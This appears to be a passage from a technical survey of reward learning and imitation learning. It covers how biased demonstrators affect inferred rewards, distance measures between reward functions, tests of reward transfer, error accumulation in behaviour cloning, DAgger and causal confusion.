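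$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^{*}\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a more accurate model of the expert lowers the limit on the error. The constant $c$ comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

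They also bound the divergence for experts with a wrong discount factor or mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, but the bounds can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The only unknown to infer was the pad's position. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's position using models of the expert that ranged from near-optimal play to this imitation. The estimate steadily improved as the model came closer to the imitation.

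The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different problems. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and in Lunar Lander that reward is a single number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so a small modelling error can combine with the ambiguity described in the previous section. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure distance between parameters, although two rewards with similar parameters can lead to very different behaviour. This gives practitioners a reason to keep the number of unknown parameters small when the task allows it.

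### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and planners that were over- or underconfident about the outcomes of their moves. Half of the demonstrators also chose noisily. The network had 8,000 demonstrations from each kind.

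Because of the impossibility result, they needed a normative assumption, and they tried two. In one version, the learner was given the demonstrator's reward in 7,000 of the tasks, used those tasks to learn the demonstrator's planner, and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards and started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted that network and its reward estimates together. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner earned when it planned with the inferred rewards, averaged over all demonstrators.

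| How the network learned to model the demonstrator | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Trained on optimal behaviour only | 67.0% |
| Trained on Boltzmann behaviour only | 79.7% |
| Trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started as optimal, then adjusted with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Adjusted with the rewards, without the optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a normative assumption, the learner inferred rewards that were almost worthless, but it was the best method at predicting what demonstrators would do when the walls moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started as optimal.

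The network used to learn the bias planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning led to 98% of the reward and the learned planners to about 87%. The exact planner, which assumed no bias, also did better on every biased demonstrator that chose without noise. Most of these demonstrators still ended up at the best square, which was enough to identify it. But the exact planner's score fell below 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators, so its average was only 72%.

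Choosing a specific bias by hand can also go wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

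Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much the choice of expert model affects the inferred reward. They simulated several biases, each by changing one part of the planning calculation, such as the discounting or the beliefs about what actions do. They then inferred rewards in 20 small random environments, in a grid and in a driving simulator. Treating a biased expert as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior.

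When the observer had the right model, however, most biases could make the expert more informative than a perfectly rational one. In the driving simulator, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they strongly valued speed, and merged otherwise. Bayesian inference recovered about half of the available information about the short-sighted drivers' preferences, and almost none about the far-sighted drivers' preferences.

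The model of the expert's bias did not have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than treating the mistakes as random noise. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness was better than none. All these experts were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it.

Recent work covers more kinds of bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the expert's policy is fixed and studies people who are still learning the task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) covers demonstrators who neglect some features of a task. The robot asks for more demonstrations aimed at those features, then fits one reward to all the data while allowing the person's attention to differ between the original and new demonstrations. *Estimating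 cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the biases themselves, including those that arise from what people pay attention to when they plan.

### Varying the behavioural model

A practitioner can't prove that a behavioural model is right, but can test how much the conclusion depends on it. The simplest way is to fit the same demonstrations with several models, such as ones in which the expert plans over a shorter horizon, discounts hyperbolically, or has mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. Varying $\beta$ alone is a poor test, since Skalse and Abate show that it may only rescale the reward. The comparison should also cover how the rewards rank policies, because different rewards can produce the same ranking.

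In the corridor with the side passage, an observer who assumes no discounting concludes that the token is worth more than the coin. An observer who assumes the hyperbolic formula concludes only that the token is worth more than half as much as the coin. The demonstrations alone therefore don't show which prize the expert values more.

A further demonstration can help if the models predict different choices. For example, the expert could choose at the start between two doors, one leading only to the coin in six steps and the other only to the token in four. The hyperbolic discounter from the first example chooses the coin, because there is no temptation on the way. An observer who assumed no discounting would have predicted the token. Under the hyperbolic formula, the two choices together imply that the token is worth between 50% and 71% as much as the coin. The true figure is 60%.

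Tasks with a known goal are also useful, because if the experimenter tells the expert the exact goal and the expert tries to achieve it, any consistent shortfall is evidence about the planner. Shah and colleagues' most successful method uses this idea, but it works only if the expert makes the same kinds of mistake in the other tasks.

Choosing between the models by how accurately they predict new actions is unsafe, as the learner that earned 2.6% shows. If several plausible models still lead to different recommendations, Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, or using a cautious planner that allows for errors in the reward. Agreement between the models is reassuring only about the assumptions they don't share. If they all assume that people mostly try to get what they want, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

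## Checking a recovered reward before using it elsewhere

It makes sense to check a recovered reward before planning with it in a new environment. Researchers who run a benchmark know the true reward, so they can compare the recovered one with it directly. They can also optimise the recovered reward in a changed environment and see how the resulting policy behaves. Either check can give a false result if it covers too few situations.

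### Why comparing the numbers misleads

Suppose the true corridor reward is 1 point for the coin, and an algorithm returns a reward of 100 points. The two functions are far apart numerically, but they rank all policies identically. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the coin are almost equal, but a player who optimised the second would avoid the coin. Shaping can also make equivalent rewards look completely different.

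A better measure is regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the recovered one. Someone who relies on the recovered reward might replace policy $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ whenever $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$. As a share of everything at stake, the loss is

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J_1(\pi)}.$$

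*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines worst-case regret as the most true reward that can be lost by switching from one policy to another that scores at least as well under the recovered reward. This is stricter than comparing only the policies that are optimal under each reward, and more realistic, since training often stops before it reaches an optimum.

### Three distances between rewards

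Three published methods estimate how different two rewards are without training a policy. Each removes shaping, divides out the scale and measures the remaining difference.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first calculates $m(s)$, the average reward for a jump from state $s$ to a randomly drawn state after a random action. The adjusted reward is then

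$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and $m(s)$ by the same amount, so the shaping cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

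If $R$ is the true reward and $D$ is the EPIC distance, the optimal policy for the recovered reward loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The constant $K$ is large if the sample rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make. EPIC does not use the dynamics, so the bound applies to any dynamics that the sample covers adequately. In one example, two rewards on a small grid have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the floor becomes slippery, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour around a cliff, a difference that watching the policies on the dry grid would not have revealed.

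EPIC's random jumps between states include impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can have arbitrary values there, because its training data contained nothing similar. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment. The paper tests DARD on two learned rewards for a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on the first scored 82.3, and one trained on the second scored only 32.8. With transitions from random actions, EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true one (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the better reward), whereas DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better). However, DARD can be sensitive to noise when all neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward.

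STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also remove next-state redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as random play, calculate its expected return $V^{\pi}$ from each state, and replace the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right].$$

The result is how much better taking action $a$ is than following $\pi$. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance, multiplied by suitable constants, bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is small exactly when the distance is small.

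EPIC lacks the lower bound, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. Its upper bound can also be uninformative, since $\lVert R\rVert_2$ can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Bounds on regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | Upper bound for optimal policies, under any dynamics the sample covers |
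| DARD | Shaping and scale | None proved |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and redistribution | Upper and lower bounds, for one environment |

The STARC bounds apply to a single environment, so the calculation should use the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. Samples from that environment are enough. EPIC remains useful when the new dynamics are unknown.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance between two rewards had a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Distance estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

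### A case with three actions

In an example environment with one state and three actions, the true rewards are $(1, 0, -1)$ and the recovered rewards are $(1, -1, 0)$. Random play averages 0 under both, so the first step of the STARC calculation changes nothing. Each reward vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, and dividing by it gives $(0.71, 0, -0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71, 0)$. The distance between these is 1, which is halved to 0.5 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1.

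Both rewards rank the first action highest, so a perfect optimiser of the recovered reward would lose nothing. But the recovered reward scores the third action and an even mix of the first two equally, at 0. Under the true reward, the mix averages 0.5 and the third action scores −1. Replacing the mix with the third action lowers the true reward by 1.5 out of a possible 2, which is the worst-case regret for this pair of rewards.

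The error matters if the first action becomes unavailable, because a planner using the recovered reward would then choose the third action, the worst of all. Gleave and colleagues use a similar example to argue against judging a reward only by the policy it produces in the original environment.

These distances also depend on which situations the sample contains. All three distances between "reach the coin" and "go right" are 0 unless the sample includes layouts where the coin isn't at the right end.

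Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare a recovered reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward to a large set of human data, then comparing it with reward models that take fewer resources to train. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$, but $\epsilon$ is hard to determine.

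### Optimising the reward afresh

A more common check is to freeze the recovered reward, change the environment, and train a policy from scratch on that reward. The tester then scores the policy with the true reward or has people judge its behaviour. If the policy does badly, either the reward or the training algorithm could be the cause, so it helps to train another policy on the true reward for comparison.

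*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) used this check to test AIRL. It compared rewards that depended only on the state with rewards that could also depend on the action and so could incorporate the old dynamics.

In the first task, a point had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a goal. In the test, the wall had moved, and the only way past was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led to policies that reached the goal. A policy copied with GAIL scored −29.9 on average, and the two versions of an older adversarial method scored −40.2 and −41.8. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged agents to follow the old route, which was now blocked.

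The second task used a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. It learned to run forwards, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body around and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130.3. The copied GAIL policy scored −58.8. The recovered reward was the best of the learned ones, but it still led to less than half the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward.

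### When do state-only rewards transfer?

Gleave and colleagues later repeated the maze experiment, with much worse results for AIRL. They also fitted rewards to directly labelled scores and to preferences between trajectories. This table shows the true return of new policies trained on each reward, together with the EPIC distance measured on random exploration:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Original maze | Changed maze |
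|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to labelled scores | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The new policies also failed in the original maze, so the move to a new one was not the main problem. The policies that AIRL had trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, scoring −5.4 and −5.1, so testing only those policies would have hidden the failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made, but not on the transitions that a new policy tries while learning.

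The ant result has also been hard to repeat. *f-IRL* (2020) reports being unable to match AIRL's published performance on the same task. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a variant of AIRL failed to relearn walking on a changed ant, and suggests that the leg sizes Fu and colleagues chose may have made relearning easier.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the reinforcement-learning algorithms used with AIRL. They recommend recovering the reward with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's data, because it makes training more stable. For the new environment they recommend SAC, which needs less new data because it reuses old data. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this combination on the maze and the ant. For each task, the researchers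 saved the reward at six points during the last million training steps and trained new policies on each saved reward. The new policies performed consistently well, so the method is unlikely to have succeeded only because training stopped at a lucky point.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that a state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

$$\text{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1,$$

where $P$ contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|S|$ is the number of states. They show that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy this condition. However, the chessboard grid described earlier, where every move leads to a cell of the other colour, is a counterexample to the claim. If the expert can get from any cell to any other, the rank condition holds. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, an observer could add 0.99 to the reward of every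 white cell and subtract 1 from every black cell without changing the ranking of any policies. The additions cancel along every path, apart from an amount fixed by the starting cell. If a later version of the grid let the player stand still, the altered reward would pay 0.99 extra per step for waiting on a white cell. The linking condition that Fu and colleagues used rules out this case, so it is the safer one to check.

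### Small average errors that optimisation finds

A recovered reward can be accurate on nearly all the data and still lead to a very bad policy. Suppose a learned corridor reward is correct everywhere except in a small alcove, where it gives 10 points per step instead of 0. If only one training step in 10,000 is in the alcove, the average error on the training data is 0.001 points per step. But a planner that optimises this reward will send the agent to the alcove and keep it there, so the agent will never collect the coin.

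The average error was small only because the alcove was rare in the data, but the new policy spends almost all its time there. The alcove makes up 1/10,000 of the data, so the constant $K$ in EPIC's bound is about 10,000, and the bound is useful only if the reward is extremely accurate. A held-out test set from the same distribution as the training data doesn't help.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show that a reward can measure as close to the true one and still produce bad policies. Mirage matches the true maze reward except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert and 0.017 on random exploration. Policies trained on it nevertheless scored about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 when the sample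 combined expert and random behaviour, because the expert behaviour often got past the wall and the random behaviour then strayed far enough from the goal to reach the state where the rewards differ.

A recovered reward should be tested on varied behaviour, including the behaviour of policies that optimise it. A tester who trains a policy on the reward, adds its transitions to the test data and checks the reward again will at least examine the transitions where that policy exploits errors in the reward.

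### Choosing cautiously among the remaining rewards

If several rewards still fit after all the checks, a planner does not have to pick one and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst loss is smallest:

$$\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards consistent with the evidence, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from option $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. For planning in a new environment, $x$ is a policy and $L$ is its regret.

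In the earlier choice between actions a and b, a was worth 0 under one candidate reward and 2 under the other after the environment changed, while b was worth 0.5 under both. Always choosing a could lose 0.5 compared with the better action, and always choosing b could lose 1.5. Choosing a with probability 0.75 and b otherwise limits the expected loss to 0.375 under either candidate.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, has the narrower task of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. In their simulation, a person, Alice, assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The learner uses six pieces of evidence about her preferences, including demonstrations and comparisons, to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the evidence is consistent with any value from −0.62 to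 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

The range includes negative values, so the evidence does not settle which policy Alice prefers. A user who saw only the estimate of 0.2 would not know that. The method also assumes that the true reward is in the set, which may be false if the behavioural model is wrong. If the set includes extreme rewards that nobody believes, they can dominate the decision. The Bayesian approach avoids this by weighting rewards by their probability, but it needs a prior.

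### Using the demonstrator's intent

Knowledge about what people usually want can also reduce the ambiguity. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) use a language model to bring in this knowledge. In their example, a person shows a robot how to pack a bag by putting in a paintbrush. The robot might learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, although the person wanted it to pack art supplies. It would then have no reliable way to score modelling clay.

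GIFT first prompts the language model to compare the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories, such as the shortest path, and describe the intent behind the difference. When the robot meets new objects, the model identifies which of them serve that intent. GIFT leaves the learned reward unchanged but treats each relevant object as its counterpart from training, so the clay counts as a paintbrush, and treats the others as distractors.

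The tests of GIFT used a simulated robot arm and more than 50 unseen objects in four tasks: carrying a mug without passing over electronics, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack, and storing items in a drawer. The main measure was how often the reward correctly predicted which of two trajectories a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with a language model that had not been told the intent. Matching by appearance confused a broomstick with a paintbrush, and matching by description did the same with a toothbrush.

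Two of the tasks were also recreated with a physical arm and objects that were not used in training. GIFT's reward favoured packing the clay as an art supply and storing a phone as a valuable, and it treated the misleading objects as distractors.

These results show that a language model's common sense can be a useful prior, but not that the demonstrations contained enough information to determine the intent. A metal paintbrush could belong with a wooden pencil because both are art supplies, or with a screwdriver because both are metal. In the corridor, a language model would probably predict that the player wants the coin, but only because people usually do. GIFT doesn't yet measure confidence in the inferred intent or decline to act when confidence is low. Its experiments also gave the language model clean object descriptions, which a robot working from camera images might not have.

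## Copying the expert directly, and what the copy picks up

Behaviour cloning trains a policy directly on the demonstrations, without inferring a reward. It suits skills that people can show more easily than describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Cloning avoids errors in an inferred reward, but the policy can still make mistakes the expert never made, or respond to the wrong features of a situation.

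### What the loss measures

Given $n$ recorded rounds of $T$ steps each, cloning looks for the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)},$$

where $a_t^i$ is the action the expert took in state $s_t^i$. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99, that step adds 0.01 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

The sum covers only states the expert visited and doesn't include the expert's objective. In the corridor, a policy that heads for the coin and one that always goes right both have zero loss. The network and the training algorithm determine which of the two training produces.

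### How errors accumulate

A clone's mistakes affect its next input, unlike an ordinary classifier's. One wrong action can take the clone to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a classical bound on this effect. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. Its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon T^2$. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$. No policy can have a total loss above 100 in that case, so the bound guarantees nothing. A bound of $\epsilon T$ would give 1 in the same example.

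The $T^2$ appears when the clone can't recover from mistakes. For example, a clone that walks along a narrow ledge, with a 1% chance of slipping at each step and no way back up, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and spends an average of 37 of them off the ledge. With a 0.1% chance of slipping, it would lose about five steps on average, or half of $\epsilon T^2$, because it could fall at any of the 100 steps and would then lose about 50 steps on average. If it could climb straight back up after each slip, it would lose only 0.1 steps on average at the same slip rate.

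Ross and colleagues also give a linear bound for a learner with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. In the corridor, where each step has a cost of 1, a wrong step left adds two steps, so $u$ is 2. On the ledge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

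### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate on the states the learner itself reaches. DAgger first trains a clone on ordinary demonstrations. The clone then acts, and the expert gives the right action for each state it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

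"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner had to steer from a low-resolution image. More laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the policy trained by behavioral cloning, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

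In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a situation missing from its data, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger's policies reached such positions during training and learned to get past the obstacles. They travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200.

The drawback is that the expert must be available throughout training and able to judge situations it did not get into itself. This is difficult for a human driver, especially when an early version of the policy is steering towards a wall.

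### When a plain clone is good enough

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as evidence that cloning was inherently worse than interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the difference came from the analysis and the choice of loss. Let $R$ be the largest total reward available in a round, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, a clone trained with the logarithmic loss above satisfies

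$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number of steps in a round does not appear in the bound on the loss. With 1,000 candidate policies, about 850 demonstrations keep the loss below a tenth of $R$ with 95% confidence, whether a round lasts ten steps or 10,000.

The proof works with whole rounds instead of single steps. The clone loses at most $R$ times the probability that it departs from the expert's actions at any point in the round. Minimising the logarithmic loss makes this probability small as demonstrations accumulate. The ledge example is consistent with the theorem, because a clone that slips in 63% of its rounds hasn't had enough demonstrations for the bound to be useful.

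If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly with the number of steps, as it does for DAgger in favourable cases. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no interactive method can improve on this rate in general. Interaction can still help in particular cases. For example, if the expert's first move is complicated but easy to correct afterwards, DAgger can succeed by learning only the correction, whereas a plain clone has to learn the move itself.

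The result relies on several conditions:

- The set of candidate policies must include the expert's.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. Otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$.
- The expert must not choose at random. For a random expert, the loss may shrink only with the square root of $n$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$.

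Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the clone the same network architecture as the expert. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer rounds did not make the clone worse. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences did make it worse, apparently because they required a more complex expert.

The first condition often fails in practice, for instance when a policy without memory copies an expert who remembers earlier events. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that the number of steps then matters again. The clone can be worse than the best available policy by a factor that grows with $T$, and no loss that adds up errors step by step can avoid this. The result also covers next-token prediction in language models, which is a form of cloning. In the experiments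 in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), error grew strongly with the number of steps for cloning and less so for DAgger. The paper suggests that an inadequate set of policies may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a further problem because a clone almost never matches them exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a smooth, deterministic clone's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances. They construct two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement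 learning without further interaction.

Simchowitz and colleagues find that more varied demonstrations help, as does action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy acting on delayed observations reduces accumulated error as much as action chunking does. The benefit of chunking therefore seems to come from predicting actions from earlier states.

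### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

All these bounds apply to a clone in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. They indicate how well the clone will match the expert there, but not which features of a situation it will respond to.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

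Suppose an expert brakes for ten consecutive steps in every hundred. The rule "repeat the previous action" predicts the expert's action correctly 98% of the time, since it fails only when braking starts and when it ends. But a car that follows this rule and isn't braking at the start will never brake, because it repeats its own previous action rather than the expert's. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and errs on 5% of steps would score worse on held-out recordings but be much safer on the road.

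De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave some clones the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. These clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better than the other clones did but scored lower in the game.

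The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite as evidence from a realistic setting. The clones drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
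| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The counts of interventions and collisions varied widely. Past information can also hurt simply because a policy with more inputs needs more data. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* suggests this explanation for the poor results of policies that see their full history. The explanation doesn't fit the driving results well, because the extra information improved predictions on held-out data in that case.

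Causal confusion is related to the ambiguity in the corridor, but the driving recordings contain some evidence against the wrong rule, because the brake light is off when the driver starts to brake. Enough data may therefore eventually correct that rule, whereas the corridor recordings contain no evidence against "go right".

### Finding out which inputs matter

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by treating each input as either a cause of the expert's actions or a nuisance. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, too many to train a separate policy for each. They instead train one network, hiding a different random selection of inputs each time and supplying a record of which ones are hidden as an extra input. This network can then act as the policy for any set of causes.

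The learner can then look for the right combination of inputs in two ways. In the first, it tries different combinations in the environment and records the total reward for each round. It fits a linear regression to estimate how much each input helps, and tries the promising combinations more often. In the second, it collects states where policies using different combinations disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and favours the combination that best predicts the answers.

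In MountainCar and Hopper, the first method found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of rounds. GAIL, the adversarial method, needed about 1,500 rounds to match it on Hopper. Asking the expert also worked in both tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed, for similar results, hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

The Atari games were harder because a single pixel is rarely a meaningful cause. De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally one for each independent feature of the scene. Trying combinations of these numbers in the game improved the score in all three games, and in Pong the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the misleading symbol. Asking the expert did not work in these games. The method also depends on separating the features well.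 When the researchers mixed the inputs in MountainCar, the score fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial rounds and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to the expert.

Both methods use information that the original demonstrations lack. The trial rounds use the true reward, and the questions get new actions from the expert. The situations also matter, because trial rounds in the original corridor would not show whether a policy needs to see the coin.

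In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid using rewards or asking the expert questions by setting the starting state of each demonstration at random. The expert then acts as usual. For each input, the algorithm statistically tests whether any part of the starting state is related both to that input and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds no such part, it hides the input from the clone.

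Under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides an input that influences the expert, although it may leave some nuisance inputs visible. The assumptions include that the expert responds only to features that reflect the underlying state and that the causal relationships stay the same over time. So far, Pfrommer and colleagues have demonstrated the method on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm. In the corridor, the method would require the experimenter to vary the coin's starting position.

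### Does inferring a reward generalise better?

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning "a more generalizable alternative" to cloning. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) illustrates the argument with the board game Go. A clone of a strong player may reach a losing position unlike any in its training data. A learner that has inferred the player wants to win can practise from such positions and may learn more about Go than the recorded games contain.

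This argument combines two advantages, a better description of the task and the chance to practise. In experiments that compare the methods, the reward-based learner usually has both.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained systems to follow commands such as "go to the fruit bowl" in simulated houses. The table shows success rates in houses that were not in the training data:

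| Method | Success in new houses |
|---|---|
| Clone of the optimal policy | 8.5% |
| Reward from demonstrations, exact planner | 36.4% |
| Reward from demonstrations, ordinary reinforcement learning | 8.0% |
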